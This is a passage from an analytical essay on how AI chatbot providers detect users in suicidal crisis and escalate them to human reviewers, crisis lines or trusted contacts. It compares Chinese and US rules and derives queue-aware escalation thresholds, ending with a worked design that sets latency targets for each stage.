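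Ma's main example is the ban on pandering excessively to users, which has no accepted measure. Hours of use and the share of emotional words are only proxies for it. Promptness is much easier to measure. A standard could define it as the time from the user's message to the first successful contact, and require companies to record both times.

Even a precise deadline would apply to only some chatbots. The final measures cover services that offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants and education where no such interaction takes place. Daniel's chatbot might or might not be covered, since he might have used it for spreadsheets until the evening he lost his job. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Hong Yanqing to decide coverage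 by how the system behaves rather than by the type of product. A conversation would count as emotional if two of three conditions held: the system is actively recognising emotions, the result changes its replies, and it writes in a structured empathetic style. Under that test, the rules could start and stop applying to the same chatbot within an hour.

Companies can also withdraw features. *热点回应丨AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (崔, 2026) reports that the companies behind the Chinese chatbots Doubao and Qwen announced an end to their custom agents on 15 July, the day the measures took effect. Experts quoted in the article link the decision to the agents' long memories and assigned personalities, which encourage lasting emotional ties. People who had confided in such an agent may turn to the ordinary chatbot, where the duty to contact someone is less certain to apply.

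The fines are small. A company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined up to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if someone's life or health has suffered. Even the larger fine would not pay for overnight reviewers for long. Regulators can also order a company to stop the service, which is a far greater threat.

### American state laws require a referral

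California's SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, requires AI companion companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to refer them to a crisis service. New York's AI companion law also requires a referral and a protocol for detecting such expressions. Duball notes in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that several other states have adopted similar rules on disclosure and safety.

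Neither law sets a time limit for human review, because neither requires a human to review anything. The three-hour figure in California's law applies to reminders to take a break. Software displays a referral within seconds, so a deadline for that would change little. The slow part is getting from the number on the screen to a conversation with a counsellor, which the law leaves to the user and the crisis line. From July 2027, companies in California must report each year how many referrals they issued, but that figure will not show how many people got through to anyone.

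辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, attributes the contrast with China to different views of the user. In this account, American laws treat the chatbot as a neutral tool and leave users to decide how to use it, with exceptions for extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese rules treat users as vulnerable and as part of a network of family and social ties. These views fit the use of an on-screen phone number in the United States and a call to a parent in China.

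American companies also face lawsuits. SB 243 lets users sue for damages. Singer and Sheehan regard this threat as central to California's approach, since companies may choose their own safeguards but must pay if these fail. Courts may apply older law as well. In a case against Character.AI, which offers chats with fictional characters, a mother alleged that one of them had subtly encouraged her son's suicidal thoughts. Duan and colleagues at Han Kun recount that a federal court in Florida declined at an early stage to treat the chatbot's output as automatically protected speech, and let claims about the app's design proceed under product liability law. The parties later settled, so the court never decided whether the design was at fault.

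A company can be liable for a delay that no statute mentions. A family could argue that the company knew of the danger at 23:50 and had no good reason to wait until morning. But courts consider such claims case by case, years after the event. The risk of being sued could lead one company to hire more reviewers and another to avoid reading conversations at all, so that nobody could accuse its staff of having known.

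### The dispute over takeover and privacy

The case for live takeover is that it reaches the user while he is still writing. It does not require an address, an accepted invitation or a relative who is awake, and it works even for people like Rottenberg, who had told nobody close to her. These are strong advantages when there is little time to intervene, and they presumably explain why the Chinese drafters wanted it.

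According to Singer and Sheehan, Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law, objects that a stranger who suddenly appears in a sensitive conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse. Daniel has chosen a chatbot because he doesn't want to burden anyone. At 00:08 a person he has never met starts to type, and he realises that she has read the past hour of the conversation. He may feel relieved, or he may close the app and lose the only conversation he was having.

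Companies could make a human's arrival less of a shock by explaining the possibility when people sign up, asking before anyone joins, and keeping the chatbot in the conversation so that the user can decline without being left alone. Supportiv avoids the problem because its users know from the start that moderators are present. But if companies ask first, some of the people who refuse will be in the greatest danger. Daum's objection and the reply to it are both predictions about how people will react. The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues suggests that both are right about some users, since participants were divided on an immediate connection to a human.

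Staffing is a separate obstacle. If each of the 1.8 million people a week had a 53-minute conversation, the average length of a text exchange with 988, the company would need about 53,000 counsellors working 30 hours a week. Even if each counsellor handled two conversations at once, the company would need over twenty times as many counsellors as the Veterans Crisis Line has responders. A takeover rule for a general chatbot could therefore cover only a small, carefully selected share of these users. Otherwise, users would have to queue for a counsellor, a delay the takeover was meant to prevent.

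Notifying a contact is slower but brings someone the user knows. In OpenAI's announcement, Arthur Evans, the head of the American Psychological Association, argues that choosing a trusted person in advance can make it easier to reach out while preserving the user's autonomy. A friend can also visit and stay overnight, which a remote counsellor cannot do. The drawbacks are that notification involves many steps and that the contact may be part of the problem. An adult who picks her own contact can avoid naming an abusive partner, but a child whose parents control the linked account cannot choose who is notified.

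Automatic referral is immediate, costs almost nothing per user and keeps staff out of the conversation, but it depends entirely on the user to act. It can also produce false alarms. In *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user complains that hotline messages interrupted conversations about past events and increased the distress they were meant to relieve. One complaint can't show how common this is. Human reviewers would not necessarily prevent such false alarms, since the message appears before anyone has read the conversation.

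#### Whether people would stop confiding

The privacy objection applies to both takeover and notification. In *Using AI for emotional support* (2026), the British crisis charity Samaritans says it has heard that chatbots can offer a space that feels private, safe and non-judgemental. If people learn that staff may read what they write, some will write less. Detectors would then have less text to check, so a policy meant to find more people in danger could find fewer.

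How much this matters depends on two quantities. Let $h$ be the share of people whom human review helps if they confide, $r$ the share whom an automatic referral helps, and $q$ the share who stop confiding because of the review. If people who stay silent get no help, review does better when

$$(1-q)\,h > r.$$

Suppose that review helps 20 in 100 users and a referral helps 10 in 100. Review then helps more people as long as fewer than half of users fall silent. If delays reduce the 20 to 12, review loses that advantage once more than one in six users fall silent. Slow review is also harder to justify on privacy grounds, because people give up the same privacy for less help.

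Defenders of human review can argue that it also protects privacy. If software alerted families without review, every false alarm would tell a parent or spouse that the user might be suicidal. At a positive predictive value of 15%, 85 of every 100 alerts would be false. A trained stranger who reads the conversation and decides to do nothing reveals far less to the people in the user's life. OpenAI's rule that staff must approve every notification makes sense for this reason, even though it can add an hour or more. The argument is weaker against a policy of referral alone, because then neither a stranger nor the family learns anything.

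Rottenberg's case supports both sides. She told ChatGPT what she told no one else, which suggests the chat's privacy helped her speak. Her mother believes the chatbot also kept her from opening up to others. If she had known a reviewer might read the conversation, she might have hidden her thoughts there too, or told her therapist instead.

OpenAI could use Trusted Contact to estimate $q$, at least for people willing to enrol. It could offer the feature to randomly chosen groups of users at different times and compare how often each group mentions suicidal thoughts. A large drop among those offered it first would suggest that some had stopped confiding. OpenAI would still have to find out whether they had turned to a friend instead, perhaps by surveying them some weeks later.

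## What to automate, what to defer and when to escalate

A company with too few reviewers to check every flagged conversation can still choose which actions wait for a reviewer. The choice depends on how soon an action must happen to be useful and how much harm it does if the alarm is false.

| Action | Useful within | Can software do it alone? | Can anyone undo it? | If no reviewer is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
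| Adapt the chatbot's reply | Seconds | Yes | Mostly | Go ahead |
| Bring a person into the conversation | Minutes | Only the offer | No, the user knows that someone has read the chat | The chatbot stays and helps the user reach a crisis line |
| Notify a contact or emergency services | Minutes to hours | It can send the message, but a person should normally decide | No | Follow the choice the user made in advance |
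| Suspend or restore an account | Days | Partly | Usually | Wait |
| Audit conversations and retrain the detector | Days | Partly | Yes, by restoring the old version | Wait, up to a fixed date |

### Actions in order of deadline

Most mistakes in a reply are easy to correct. If the chatbot asks a user whether he is thinking of suicide when he was only quoting a lyric, he can say so in his next message. But nobody can take back information such as a lethal dose once he has read it, so software has to withhold it before the reply appears.

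An automatic layer can improve a chatbot's replies without making it overreact. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) added such a layer to two general-purpose language models and tested them in multi-turn mental health conversations. The models failed to respond adequately to a crisis significantly less often, while needless escalations did not increase and the conversations kept their rapport. The study measured what the chatbots wrote, so it does not show whether more users would have sought help.

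The reply can also prepare the user for the slower actions. In interviews for *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, 16 mental health experts described contact with other people as essential in a crisis. The researchers conclude that a chatbot should make the user more ready to take a positive step while defusing any intention to do harm. If Daniel has already agreed that he would like to talk to someone, he may be less startled when a reviewer joins the chat.

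The software should check the queue before it offers a user in crisis a conversation with a human responder. An offer followed by 20 minutes of silence could be worse than no offer, especially for someone who already feels like a burden. If no responder is free, the chatbot can say so and stay in the conversation while the user calls a crisis line.

Neither alerting a contact automatically nor waiting for a reviewer is always safe, so a company could let users choose beforehand. When someone sets up a feature like Trusted Contact, the company could ask whether it may alert the contact without a review if no reviewer is free within 15 minutes. Users who dread a false alarm could refuse. A person should always decide whether to send the police or an ambulance, since a mistaken visit can be frightening and even dangerous. A user who writes that he has taken an overdose can't wait for that decision,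 so the chatbot's next message should urge him to call an ambulance.

Account decisions can usually wait for days, but a company should separate them from decisions about warning someone. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account months before the attack. The ban could have waited, but the decision about whether to tell the police had a deadline that nobody could know. Automatically suspending an account in the middle of a crisis would also end a conversation that might be keeping the user occupied.

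### Weighing a missed crisis against a false alarm

Decision theory offers a simple rule for when to send a conversation to a reviewer. Let $p$ be the probability that it is a true crisis, $F$ the harm of missing a crisis and $A$ the harm of a false alarm. Ignoring the conversation costs $pF$ on average, and escalating it costs $(1-p)A$. Escalation is the better choice when $p$ exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{A}{A+F}.$$

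To set the ratio for Cerebral's detector, Swaminathan and colleagues surveyed six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists. They asked how many harmless messages each would read to avoid missing one crisis. After discussing the answers, the team settled on 20. With $A = 1$ and $F = 20$, the threshold is 1/21, or 0.048.

The ratio of 20 false alarms to one crisis applies to the least certain message worth reading, not to all the messages reviewers read. In October 2022, Cerebral's specialists read about one false alarm for every two crises, because most of the messages they saw were far more likely to be crises than the threshold required.

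A company also can't reuse the number for other actions. The survey covered the trouble of reading a harmless message, which is small. Telling Daniel's sister that he may be suicidal when he isn't does much more harm. If it is five times as bad as a needless review, the threshold for notifying her is 5/25, or 0.2. The paper lists no patients among the people surveyed, and patients might have chosen a different ratio.

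The formula works only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about 5% of messages scored 0.05 really are crises. About a third of the messages Cerebral used to train its detector were crises, compared with about one in 200 in actual use, and this difference tends to inflate the scores. According to the paper, the cut-off in use was 0.01 rather than 0.048. With a calibrated detector, that cut-off would mean treating a missed crisis as 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

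Even the cut-off of 0.01 is doubtful. Swaminathan and colleagues report a median score of 0.019 for harmless messages in October, so a cut-off of 0.01 would have flagged more than half of those the model scored, but they report that it wrongly flagged only 3%. Perhaps the real cut-off was higher. A company that wants to copy the method should check its scores against reviewed cases before relying on any cut-off.

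### What delay does to the threshold

The rule above assumes that a reviewer is free at once and that no case holds up another. The following extension, derived here rather than taken from a published study, drops both assumptions. Let $q$ be the probability that the review is in time, and $w$ the cost each case imposes on others by making them wait. Assume that a late review is worthless. Escalating a conversation then costs

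$$(1-p)A + w + p(1-q)F,$$

which adds up the false alarms, the delay to others and the crises that reviewers reach too late. This is less than $pF$, the cost of ignoring the conversation, when $p$ exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{A+w}{A+qF}.$$

With $A = 1$, $F = 20$ and $q = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.09 if the case delays nobody ($w = 0$) and 0.18 if $w = 1$. If $w$ is greater than $qF$, even a case that is certainly a crisis isn't worth adding to the queue, because the delay would harm the others waiting more than the review could help.

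A late review can still help a suicidal person, since the desire to die can last for most of a day. If a late review has a share $v$ of the value of a timely one, instead of none as assumed so far, $q$ in the formula becomes $q + (1-q)v$. With $v = 0.4$, the two thresholds fall to 0.07 and 0.13.

A company can estimate $w$ from its own queue. The earlier example had 40 flags an hour and six-minute reviews. If two-thirds of the flags are real and the mean intervention window is 30 minutes, the in-time formula from queueing theory gives the number of other people who lose a timely review when one more conversation an hour joins the queue.

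| Reviewers on duty | Utilisation | Reviews finished in time ($q$) | Delay cost of one more case ($w$) | Escalation threshold ($p^*$) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 50% | 83% | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 67% | 81% | 1.6 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 80% | 76% | 6.8 | 0.49 |

With five reviewers, every three additional cases sent for review cause one other person in danger to miss a timely review. The team should therefore not review a conversation with a 40% chance of being a crisis, even though it finishes 76% of its reviews in time and its utilisation looks unremarkable. Three more reviewers would lower the threshold for review to a 7% chance.

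These thresholds assume that reviewers take the oldest case first. If they take the most likely crises first, an uncertain case mostly waits behind the others and delays few of them, so $w$ is smaller and the threshold can be lower. Ranking the queue can therefore partly replace excluding people from it. But an uncertain case at the back of a busy queue may wait so long that the review is of little use.

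#### Why automated actions need their own threshold

As reviewers fall behind, fewer conversations are worth their time. The chatbot's reply doesn't wait in a queue, so for the reply $w$ is 0 and $q$ is 1 however busy the reviewers are. Suppose that asking directly about suicide and giving a crisis line's number does a quarter as much good as a timely review, and that doing so needlessly does a twentieth as much harm as a needless review. The threshold for adapting the reply is then 0.05/(0.05 + 5), or about 0.01.

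If a company uses the same threshold for the chatbot's automatic response and for human review, either the chatbot will react too seldom or the review queue will be too long. Lowering the threshold can even delay help for the people in most danger. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a radiologist who was busy 80% of the time and had software that detected only blocked brain arteries. Patients with blockages saved the most time when the software wrongly flagged about 20% of scans without a blockage. Above that rate, they saved less time, and the extra wait for patients with subdural bleeds grew from under 15 minutes to about 50.

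Reviewers who see many false alarms may also come to distrust later alerts, as may have happened to the dispatchers in Copenhagen. The formulas don't account for this effect.

### Thresholds that move with the backlog

If the right threshold for escalation depends on how busy reviewers are, it should change during the day. *Operating Imperfect AI* derives such a threshold for a system that either handles a task itself or passes it to a person. The system should pass the task on if the expected harm of a mistake exceeds the burden of a review plus the burden of making the queue one case longer. Each additional case in the queue adds a greater burden than the last, so the threshold rises with the backlog.

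The model also allows for changes in the software's reliability. If users start to write about suicide in slang the detector hasn't seen, its low scores become less reassuring. The threshold should then fall, but only if the greater risk of mistakes outweighs the extra congestion, because a detector that needs more human help also fills the queue faster.

In the paper's simulation, a moving threshold cut total costs by 55% compared with a fixed one, from 58 to 26 per minute. But the fixed threshold sent so few tasks to the five reviewers that they had an average of 0.22 tasks between them and were nearly always idle. Under the paper's assumptions, a fixed threshold that sent reviewers the riskiest 40% of tasks would cost about 24 per minute, less than the supposedly optimal moving threshold. The argument about waiting costs is sound, but the simulation doesn't show how much a company would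 gain by using a moving threshold instead of a sensible fixed one.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) reach a similar rule in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* for language models that can refer uncertain questions to experts. They tested it on mathematics and medical exam questions. Taking the queue into account brought no benefit when the experts could clear each question before the next arrived, but it became important once questions piled up. A crisis team with plenty of spare capacity may therefore not need a moving threshold.

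*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* proposes an easy-to-run rule for social media. Software estimates how much harm a wrong decision about a post would do over the remaining time people will see it. It sends the post to a moderator if this harm, suitably weighted, exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. The paper contrasts this with the usual practice of setting two fixed thresholds, where software removes posts above the upper one, keeps those below the lower one and sends only those in between to moderators.

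A crisis service shouldn't copy the upper limit above which moderation software acts without human review. A moderator has little to add when the software is nearly certain that a post is harmful, because removing the post solves the problem. But Daniel would still need help after being shown a phone number, and the cases the software is most certain about are the ones that most need a person.

#### Learning from cases that nobody reads

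A high threshold also limits what a company can learn, because the company finds out whether the software was right only when someone reads the conversation. Saketos and colleagues show that if the first few reviews happen to make a certain kind of answer look safe, the system can stop referring such answers, so no one discovers the mistake.

Their algorithm avoids this by assuming the lowest accuracy that the evidence allows. In a run of 50,000 questions, a confidence level at which the model had answered 10 out of 10 questions correctly would count as only 27% accurate, rising to 88% after 100 out of 100. In a chatbot, this approach would send unfamiliar kinds of message to reviewers first and handle them automatically only after many reviews.

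The method assumes that experts are always right, which is reasonable for exam questions but less so for a reviewer's guess about what Daniel will do tonight. It also uses the most reviewer time when the system is new. A less time-consuming safeguard is to have staff read a small random sample of conversations below the threshold on quiet days.

#### A threshold that changed because clinicians were overloaded

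The audit in *Beyond Simulations* shows a real service adjusting its threshold to the number of conversations its clinicians could handle. A language model checked each conversation four times. In September 2025, clinicians received any conversation that at least one check flagged. This produced more false alarms than they could keep up with, so the researchers required three flags for the December batch.

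Such a change mainly affects subtle cases. Suppose that each check has an independent 95% chance of catching an obvious crisis and a 50% chance of catching a subtle one. The stricter rule still catches 99% of the obvious crises, but it catches only 31% of the subtle ones, down from 94%. Four checks by the same model are unlikely to be independent, so the real drop was probably smaller. The audit took place after the conversations, so no user was waiting for its result, but in a live service a similar change would affect which users get a reviewer.

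### Whether the chance of help should depend on the queue

Two people might send the same ambiguous sentence, which the software gives a 10% chance of being a crisis. One writes on a quiet afternoon, and a reviewer reads the message. The other writes at 2 a.m., just after a celebrity's suicide, when the threshold for review has risen to 15%, and no reviewer reads it. It seems unfair that human review of one person's message should depend on what strangers are sending.

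The unfairness is also likely to fall on the most dangerous hours. At Crisis Text Line, texters at imminent risk arrive mostly between midnight and 4 a.m., when a company may have few staff on duty. In the office model by Bartolucci and Vivo, a reviewer checks a draft only if its risk of error exceeds

$$\frac{\text{congestion cost of the reviewer's time}}{\text{effectiveness of review} \times \text{cost of a missed error}}.$$

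A longer queue raises the numerator, so reviewers skip more drafts and spend less time on the ones they check. In the paper's example, a draft with a 50% risk of error gets about 46 minutes of review on an ordinary day and 13 on a busy one. If a crisis team raised its threshold during a surge, its reviewers could likewise end up rushing the drafts they still checked.

A fixed threshold doesn't treat the two users equally either. At 2 a.m. the second user would enter a long queue, and a reviewer might open her case after the window had closed. Her case would also delay reviews for people who were more likely to be in danger. When there aren't enough reviewers, some users will be reviewed late or not at all. A moving threshold at least takes the likelihood of danger into account, which is a good reason to prefer it during a surge.

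A moving threshold is a poor reason to accept permanent shortages of reviewers. It keeps the queue short by turning cases away, so a manager who watches only waiting times may never notice that the team is too small. The company should set a ceiling above which every case gets a reviewer, no matter how long the queue is. *Operating Imperfect AI* shows that if cases above the ceiling arrive faster than reviewers can finish them, no threshold can keep both the safety standard and a stable queue. With 55 such cases an hour and five reviewers who together can finish 50, the backlog grows by five every hour until the company adds staff.

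A stricter threshold also can't keep up with a growing service for long. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) models institutions such as patent offices, where review remains meaningful only while the total time needed for all cases stays within the staff's capacity. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity stays the same, permanently halving the load postpones the overload by only 2.6 years, and even cutting it by 95% postpones the overload by only 11.4 years.

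Naito proposes limiting how much each institution admits for review, which makes sense for patent applications but would be cruel to people in danger. A chatbot company instead has to hire reviewers as fast as it grows or reduce false alarms per user. Naito has not fitted the theoretical model to real institutions, but the arithmetic applies to any load that grows by a steady percentage.

### A worked design

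Suppose Daniel's company has eight reviewers on duty and receives an average of 40 flags an hour, each of which takes six minutes to review. The figures below are illustrative, and a real company would have to replace them with its own.

After every message, the software uses the whole conversation to estimate the probability of a crisis. Above the lower threshold of 0.01, the chatbot asks about the user's safety, withholds dangerous information and offers a crisis line. Above the upper threshold of 0.07, a reviewer also reads the conversation. Reviewers start with the most likely and most urgent cases, and anyone who reports that an attempt has begun goes to the front of the queue.

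If the detector recognises suicidal statements better than abuse, ranking conversations by score could leave users with a violent partner at the back of the queue. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* describes how Meta's moderation system may assign a percentage of reviewers to each queue so that no queue is neglected. The crisis team could similarly reserve one reviewer in eight for dangers its detector recognises poorly.

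#### A target for each stage

Each target states what share of cases must meet a limit.

| Stage | Target |
|---|---|
| Message to adapted reply | 95% within 30 seconds |
| Flag to a reviewer opening the case | 99% within 3 minutes |
| Opening to decision | 95% within 18 minutes |
| Decision to sending a notification | 95% within 1 minute |
| Notification to the contact's answer | No promise, but the company phones a second contact after 5 minutes |

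The targets for opening and deciding come from the queueing model for eight reviewers. Reviews in that model take six minutes on average, but the target is 18 minutes because one in 20 takes at least that long.

Meeting every target doesn't ensure that most users get fast help from start to finish. If the four promised stages are independent, all four stay within their limits in only about 85% of cases. The company should also measure the total response latency for each person, including the time the contact takes to answer and reach the user.

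#### A rule for surges

When any case has waited three minutes, the upper threshold rises to its maximum of 0.15, and the company pauses its audits and calls in standby reviewers. Conversations between 0.07 and 0.15 keep the automatic safeguards, and reviewers read them once the queue is clear.

If flags triple to 120 an hour for half an hour, 60 conversations arrive, the team can finish 40, and the last person to arrive waits about 15 minutes. If a quarter of the flags fall between the two thresholds and the rule takes effect at once, only 45 join the queue, five are left over, and the last person waits under four minutes.

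This rule postpones 15 reviews. If 11% of those conversations are real crises, one or two people in danger will wait longer, perhaps too long. The company can defend that choice during a rare surge because reviewers reach many cases that are more likely to be crises sooner. If the rule applies in more than, say, one hour in 20, the company should take that as a sign that it needs more staff.

#### Daniel's evening under this design

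At 23:42 Daniel writes that he is going to kill himself tonight. The chatbot asks whether he has anything with him that he could use, and shows him a crisis line's number. With eight reviewers, there is a 94% chance that one is free immediately. In this case one is, and she reads the conversation for four minutes. At 23:46 she asks Daniel, through the chatbot, whether he would like to talk to her.

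If he accepts, he has a person with him four minutes after his message. If he doesn't answer, the company texts his sister at 23:47 and phones his second contact, a friend, at 23:52. If the friend picks up and needs 13 minutes to get someone to Daniel's flat, as the sister did, help arrives at 00:05, 23 minutes after his message instead of 62. If windows last 30 minutes on average and close at a constant rate, 46% are still open after 23 minutes, compared with 13% after 62.

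Eighteen of those 23 minutes pass after the notification. Phoning both contacts straight away would save five minutes and raise the share of open windows to 55%, but two people would then learn something that Daniel may have wanted only one to know. He could choose between these options when he names his contacts.

#### What the company should publish

The most useful figures are the median, 95th percentile and 99th percentile response latencies. The clock should start at the first message that reviewers later consider a sign of danger, not when the conversation is flagged. The company should separately report cases in which it never learned whether help arrived, because leaving them out would make the service look faster than it is.

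It should break these figures down by hour and language, since a good overall result could hide an understaffed night shift. It should also report false alarms separately for each action, because a thousand needless questions from the chatbot may matter less than ten needless calls to parents.

The company can publish the results of a random sample of the conversations that reviewers don't normally see. If it reads 300 conversations with scores between 0.01 and 0.07, averaging 0.03, it should find about nine crises. Finding 30 would mean that the detector underestimates the danger and that the upper threshold excludes people who should have had a reviewer.

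Finally, it should publish how often the surge rule applied, how many reviews it postponed and how many of those involved real crises. Besanson recommends that every threshold in an AI system have a named owner, a record of who approved it, a starting date and a history of changes. An investigator could then tell whether a user went without a reviewer because of a surge that night or because someone had quietly raised the threshold months before.
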